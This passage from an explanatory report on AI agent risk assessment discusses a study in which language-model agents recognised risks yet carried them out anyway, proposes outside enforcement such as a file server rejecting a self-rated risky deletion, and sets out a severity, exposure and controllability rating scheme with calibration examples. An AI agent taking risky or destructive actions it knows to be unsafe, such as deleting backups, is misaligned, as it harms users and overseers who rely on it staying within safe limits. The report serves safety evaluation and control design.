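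Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) more directly separated what models know about risk from how they act in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*. They started with 328 records in which agents took risky actions and tested models in three ways.

| Test | What the model did | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Said whether a short, general description of the action was risky | Over 98% |
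| Identification | Said whether the full record was risky | 60% to 88% |
| Execution | Continued the task from just before the risky action | 5% to 26% |

The method explains part of the gap. Every record was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed the first two tests perfectly. To pass the execution test, a model needed the highest of four safety scores in situations the researchers had selected because agents had already failed in them. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. But the method alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the newer models in *AURA-Eval* also sometimes recognised a risk and still acted unsafely.

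Tang and colleagues narrowed the gap by having a second copy of the same model criticise each proposed action, helped by a general description of what the agent was doing. With this check, GPT-4o's pass rate on the execution test rose from 9% to 72%. Telling GPT-4o to be careful raised it only to 54%.

An agent can help describe and rate an action, but something outside the agent has to enforce the rating. If an agent rates its own deletion command S3 and C3, the file server should reject the command whether or not the agent intends to go ahead.

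### Making ratings repeatable

Disagreements about facts are the easiest to remove. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, the assessors disagreed mostly where a document described a control but no file proved that it existed. For an agent, an operator can read the permissions, network routes and access to backups directly from the running system, count exposed runs in the logs, and give the results to every rater. The written design is not enough, since the test that led to the PyPI incident was supposed to be isolated but wasn't. Raters with these facts shouldn't disagree about whether the agent can delete the backups, though they may still disagree about whether a pharmacist would notice a wrong stock figure.

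Raters need examples of each class for such judgments. The participants in Khastgir and colleagues' workshop asked for them, and the raters in both *SAFARI* and Aviv and colleagues' study practised before they began rating. An example is most useful with a note of what would raise it to the next class, because most disagreements are between neighbouring classes. The examples below are a proposal.

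| Class | Example | Raise it one class if |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | A shop charges a customer $50 twice | The customer can replace the money only with great difficulty |
| S2 | A small business loses a contact list that it can rebuild with effort | The list was its only record of unpaid orders |
| S3 | Strangers receive identifiable health records | No higher class; record how many people it could affect |
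| E1 | The company moves its database to a new provider every few years | It moves some data a few times a year |
| E2 | Someone needs to restore a file twice a year | Someone needs to every month |
| E3 | The agent gets production access for two releases a month | It gets access on most working days |
| E4 | The agent can change live data in every session | No higher class |
| C1 | Staff stopped a faulty release in time in all 299 realistic drills | They have run only 29 drills, all successful |
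| C2 | Staff restored the data in time in all 29 realistic drills | The agent can delete the backups |
| C3 | The only safeguard is an ordinary permission prompt | No higher class |

The examples should appear on the rating form itself, since many people won't read a manual.

Two people should then rate each event without seeing each other's answers, and compare their severity, exposure and controllability ratings separately. Everyone in the workshop reached level A, but they disagreed on the ratings behind it, which comparing only the final level would have hidden. Khastgir and colleagues consider two independent teams impractical for the car industry because of the time and staff involved. An operator could reduce the work by using a second rater only where changing a rating by one class would change what the agent is allowed to do.

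When the two raters disagree, taking the higher class is cautious. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* likewise treats variation among raters as a reason to classify pessimistically. But always taking the highest class pushes ratings up as raters are added. If each rater independently has a 20% chance of rating an event too high, the result is too high 36% of the time with two raters and 89% with ten. It seems better to have a third person use the evidence to settle the disagreement, and to take the higher class only if the evidence doesn't settle it.

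That person needs written reasons from both raters. If one writes "C2 because backups exist" and the other writes "C3 because nobody has tested the backups", that person can see that a restore drill would settle the question, which the ratings alone would not show. The raters should write their reasons before they compare answers, so that neither adapts to the other. Written reasoning made the models in *SAFARI* less accurate, so a fluent explanation is not evidence that a rating is right.

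An operator can also check its old ratings for consistency by searching for near-identical events with different ratings. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared CVSS scores for vulnerabilities with identical descriptions and found Oracle's scoring consistent. The operator could also ask analysts to rate a few old events again without looking up their earlier answers.

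Raters who agree can still share a mistake. The three language models that reached an alpha of 0.91 on the scale for agents' actions all gave the most serious chains of actions the same level, which was too low. Incident records provide an outside check on ratings, as vehicle data did at Ford, where engineers had rated a battery condition E2 but the data put it at E1.

For controllability, the records have to include mistakes that people caught in time. Suppose an agent takes 100 wrong actions and people avert the harm from 95 of them, so the event should be rated C2. If the company records all five harmful cases but only 15 of the other 95, people appear to have averted harm in 15 of 20 cases, or 75%, and the event looks like C3.
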